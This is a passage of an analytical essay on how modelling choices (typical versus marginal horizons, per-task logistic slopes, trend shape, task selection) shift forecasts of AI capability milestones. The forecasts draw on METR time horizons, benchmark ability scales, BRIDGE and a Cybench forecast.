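The table gives two dates for 80% because "an 80% horizon of one hour" can have two meanings. The typical horizon is the length at which an AI model passes a task of average difficulty for that length 80% of the time. The marginal horizon is the length at which the model's average pass rate over all tasks of that length is 80%. At 50%, the two definitions agree because the easier and harder tasks balance. At 80%, the pass rate on a very hard task can be up to 80 percentage points lower, while the pass rate on a very easy one can be at most 20 points higher, so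 the marginal horizon is shorter.

Moss summarizes the effect on dates as no more than about a year. That roughly fits the accelerating trends, where the marginal date comes 10 to 14 months after the typical one, but under the straight-line trend the gap is 20 months for both task lengths. The 20-month gap agrees with Moss's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a typical horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. A horizon that doubles every 4.3 months takes about 20 months to grow from 0.8 to 21.1 minutes.

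Moss first took METR's published 80% horizons to be typical ones and concluded that they were about ten times too long. In the comments, METR staff replied that their method is closer to the marginal definition, because they fit each curve to all the tasks of a given length, including the unusually hard ones. Moss accepted that the published horizons were not typical but doubted that they were marginal either. For the newest AI model in the data, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss put the typical horizon at around 110 minutes and the marginal one at 5 minutes, while METR published 42 minutes.

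A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to report, but the statistician's own Bayesian analysis gave 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's. Tasks with only estimated human times inflate Moss's spread of difficulty and probably explain part of the disagreement.

Two further checks suggest that Moss's marginal horizons are too short. By the averaging formula, a typical slope of 1.7 and Moss's spread of difficulty should make the marginal 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon, but Moss's straight-line dates imply about a fiftieth. Differences between task slopes could explain some of the gap, because an AI model fairly often fails a task with a very shallow slope even when the task is easy for it. However, a large share of the tasks would need very shallow slopes.

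The other check comes from METR's March comparison, which included a local average of success rates. This method assumes no particular curve, so it estimates the marginal success rate directly. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, almost the same as the 70 minutes from METR's usual fit. The result supports METR's reply, although it is for a different AI model from those in Moss's examples. If the averaging formula is right, the marginal date comes about five months after the typical one, rather than 20.

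### Slopes for whole benchmarks

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best AI models gain 0.55 units of ability a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The estimate uses 1,324 scores by 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, and each benchmark has its own slope. Their robustness tests change the benchmarks, the period, the benchmark that fixes the scale, and the shape of the curve. Every version keeps separate slopes, so the tests do not show how a common slope would affect the estimated growth rate.

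The test closest to the question replaces the logistic curve with a "clipped linear" one, which stays at 0% until ability reaches a certain level, then rises in a straight line to 100% and stays there. The two curves fit almost equally well. The clipped linear curve explains 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. AIC favours the logistic curve by 18 points, and the two perform about equally well in cross-validation.

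Two curves that fit almost equally well can still give very different dates. Suppose a benchmark score is 5% today, the logistic curve has a slope of 3, and the clipped line is equally steep at 50%. If ability grows by 0.55 units a year, the logistic score reaches 50% in 21 months and the clipped score in 13. The logistic curve takes longer because it rises slowly at low scores, where the clipped line already has its full slope.

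Low scores also make the fit itself less accurate. Few AI models have scored well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data lie on the flat part of the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues think this has led them to somewhat overestimate those benchmarks' difficulty. An overestimate of 0.2 units would delay a predicted 50% score by more than four months. Most of the data for the cyber benchmark Cybench are low scores, so a forecast of cyber ability from this scale would be especially prone to this error.

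The estimated growth rate depends on which data are included. When Ho and colleagues added results from before 2023, the rate fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, so a gain of one unit would take 29 months instead of 22. When they repeatedly dropped random groups of benchmarks, 95% of the growth rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, so the same gain would take 19 to 28 months.

### Steep and shallow benchmarks in *BRIDGE*

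*BRIDGE* fits its two-parameter model to METR's tasks, the software benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, Cybench, and GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Its data include results for only about half of the possible pairings of AI model and task. On METR's tasks, each one-unit increase in difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human working time.

The 50% horizon in *BRIDGE* doubles about every six months and reaches roughly two hours for the best AI models of 2025. Once the abilities are known, the slopes affect an 80% horizon but not a 50% horizon. *BRIDGE* avoids choosing a slope by averaging the predicted pass rates of 15 neighbouring tasks at a time. The resulting 80% horizon is about 40 minutes and doubles every six to seven months.

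The fitted slopes differ greatly between benchmarks. They average 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval. If the frontier gains ability at the rate implied by a six-month doubling time, the waits for a task with each slope are:

| Slope | From 5% to 50% | From 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.92, the average for METR's tasks | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| 1.10, the average for GDPval | 19 months | 9 months |

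A forecast that assumes equal slopes gives the same date for both kinds of task if both start from a 5% pass rate. If it uses the geometric mean of the two slopes, it predicts that both will reach 50% in ten months, which is five months too late for the METR task and nine months too early for the GDPval task.

The true gap may be smaller, because the two benchmarks are graded differently. METR runs each task several times, and *BRIDGE* counts the AI model as successful if it passes at least half of the attempts, which makes slopes look steeper. If eight attempts are independent, an AI model with a 20% pass rate counts as successful 6% of the time and one with a 70% pass rate 94% of the time, so the difference between the two models in logits becomes about two and a half times as large. In practice the effect is weaker, because repeated attempts by the same AI model tend to succeed or fail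 together. For GDPval, another AI model graded each answer without seeing an expert's solution, and grading errors make slopes look shallower.

*BRIDGE* has no equal-slope fit either. It does include a simpler method, which estimates a task's difficulty from the share of AI models that passed it, and this method badly underestimates how long tasks take people. Those shares are comparable only when the same AI models attempt every task, and in *BRIDGE* different models attempted different benchmarks. The Rasch model also relies on the number of passes, but a Rasch fit would correct for this difference, so the simpler method's failure isn't evidence against equal slopes.

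Like many other analyses, *BRIDGE* drops the Cybench tasks that no AI model solved, so it can't be used to estimate when AI will solve the hardest hacking tasks.

### A cyber forecast from 2025

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast when AI agents would reach certain scores on Cybench, which tests them on hacking challenges from professional-level competitions. They drew a straight line through the best models' Elo ratings, which are based on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, and then used a logistic curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. Like Ho and colleagues, they used one slope for each benchmark.

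They made two forecasts, one for AI agents with a simple set of tools and one for the best publicly known agents:

| Cybench forecast | Simple tools | Best known agents |
|---|---|---|
| Score in January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Date of a 90% score | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The 95% interval for when the best agents will reach 90% runs from April 2026 to April 2029. Pimpale and colleagues chose their method partly by backtesting. They fitted six forecasting methods to early results from 38 AI models and used them to predict later results, much like the forward test described above. The backtest compared ways of measuring ability, such as Elo ratings and computing power, but every method used a logistic curve with one slope per benchmark. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about accuracy over a year or more.

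In the forecast, the Cybench score takes 11 months to rise from 66% to 90%, a gain of about 1.5 logits. If the January score is right but the true slope is one and a half times as steep, the score reaches 90% in August 2026 instead of December. If the true slope is only two-thirds as steep, it gets there around May 2027. Both dates are well inside the published interval.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they did not account for AI models that spend more computing power on reasoning before they answer. Their forecast for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, probably was too conservative. They predicted a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026. But in METR's results from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed four of the five RE-Bench tasks in METR's suite in 86% to 100% of attempts, and Claude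 Opus 4.5 had already passed the fifth every time. This is only a rough check, because METR's pass marks are not the same as RE-Bench scores. It also can't be used to judge the two Cybench forecasts, since progress in AI research tasks may differ from progress in hacking. Scoring those properly would require testing newer AI models with the same simple tools for one forecast and with the best public agents for the other.

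A forecast of the average Cybench score would not test the slopes of individual tasks, even if its timing were right. No published 2026 cyber forecast appears to give crossing dates under both equal and separate task slopes, and there may be none for biology either. The safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues can't fill this gap because they do not test hazardous capabilities. The available slopes are an even poorer guide for biology, because the data from METR, Epoch AI and *BRIDGE* contain no laboratory work with dangerous pathogens.

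### How slopes compare with trend shape and task selection

METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates, ahead of any choice in the analysis. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and it also revised 53. This lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Because estimates fell for the older AI models and rose for the newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

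Results for a single AI model can also depend on a few tasks. Removing the suite's public tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's horizon, a range equal to nearly 16 months of progress at a 4.3-month doubling time. The common-slope estimate of 8.4 hours is well inside that interval.

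The table compares the main choices by their effect on the date of a 50% success rate. For trend shape, it uses Moss's dates. For the other rows, it starts from a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Change in the analysis | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic trend instead of a straight line | 10 months earlier | 31 months earlier |
| METR's newer task suite instead of the older one | 4 months earlier | 16 months earlier |
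| Private tasks only | 3 months later | 3 months later |
| One slope for all AI models | 2 to 4 months later | 2 to 7 months later |

In the last row, the lower figures assume that only the current horizon changes, and the higher ones also include the flatter two-point trend. Trend shape therefore matters most for time horizons, followed by the task suite and then the slopes for AI models. The effect of trend shape can be much larger than the table shows. METR notes that in one forecast by the AI Futures group, a single parameter for how sharply growth accelerates can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

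Errors in human working times have a moderate effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts, and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, or about two months of progress. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be checked with the public data.

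Nguyen and Fithian improved on METR's predictions of held-out results by letting difficulty rise unevenly with working time, while keeping the same slope for every task. This shows that a forecaster can improve predictions by changing other parts of the model before trying to estimate each task's slope, though it doesn't show that the slopes are equal.

The choice of tasks matters much more when a forecast is extended to a new kind of work. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both double every 4.3 months, visual computer use lags software by about two to two and a half years, which is as large as the effect of trend shape on the 125-year date.

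Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that progress is rapid and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A trend based on computer-gradable tasks may therefore give dates that are too early for hazardous work that depends on judgement.

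The table omits slopes for individual tasks because nobody seems to have published the same dates with and without them. For a hard task that AI models have only just begun to pass, the slope may affect the date more than the shape of the trend does. In the examples above, which start from a 5% pass rate, changing the slope moved the date of a 50% pass rate by 11 to 14 months, whereas straight-line and accelerating trends differ little over a year or two.
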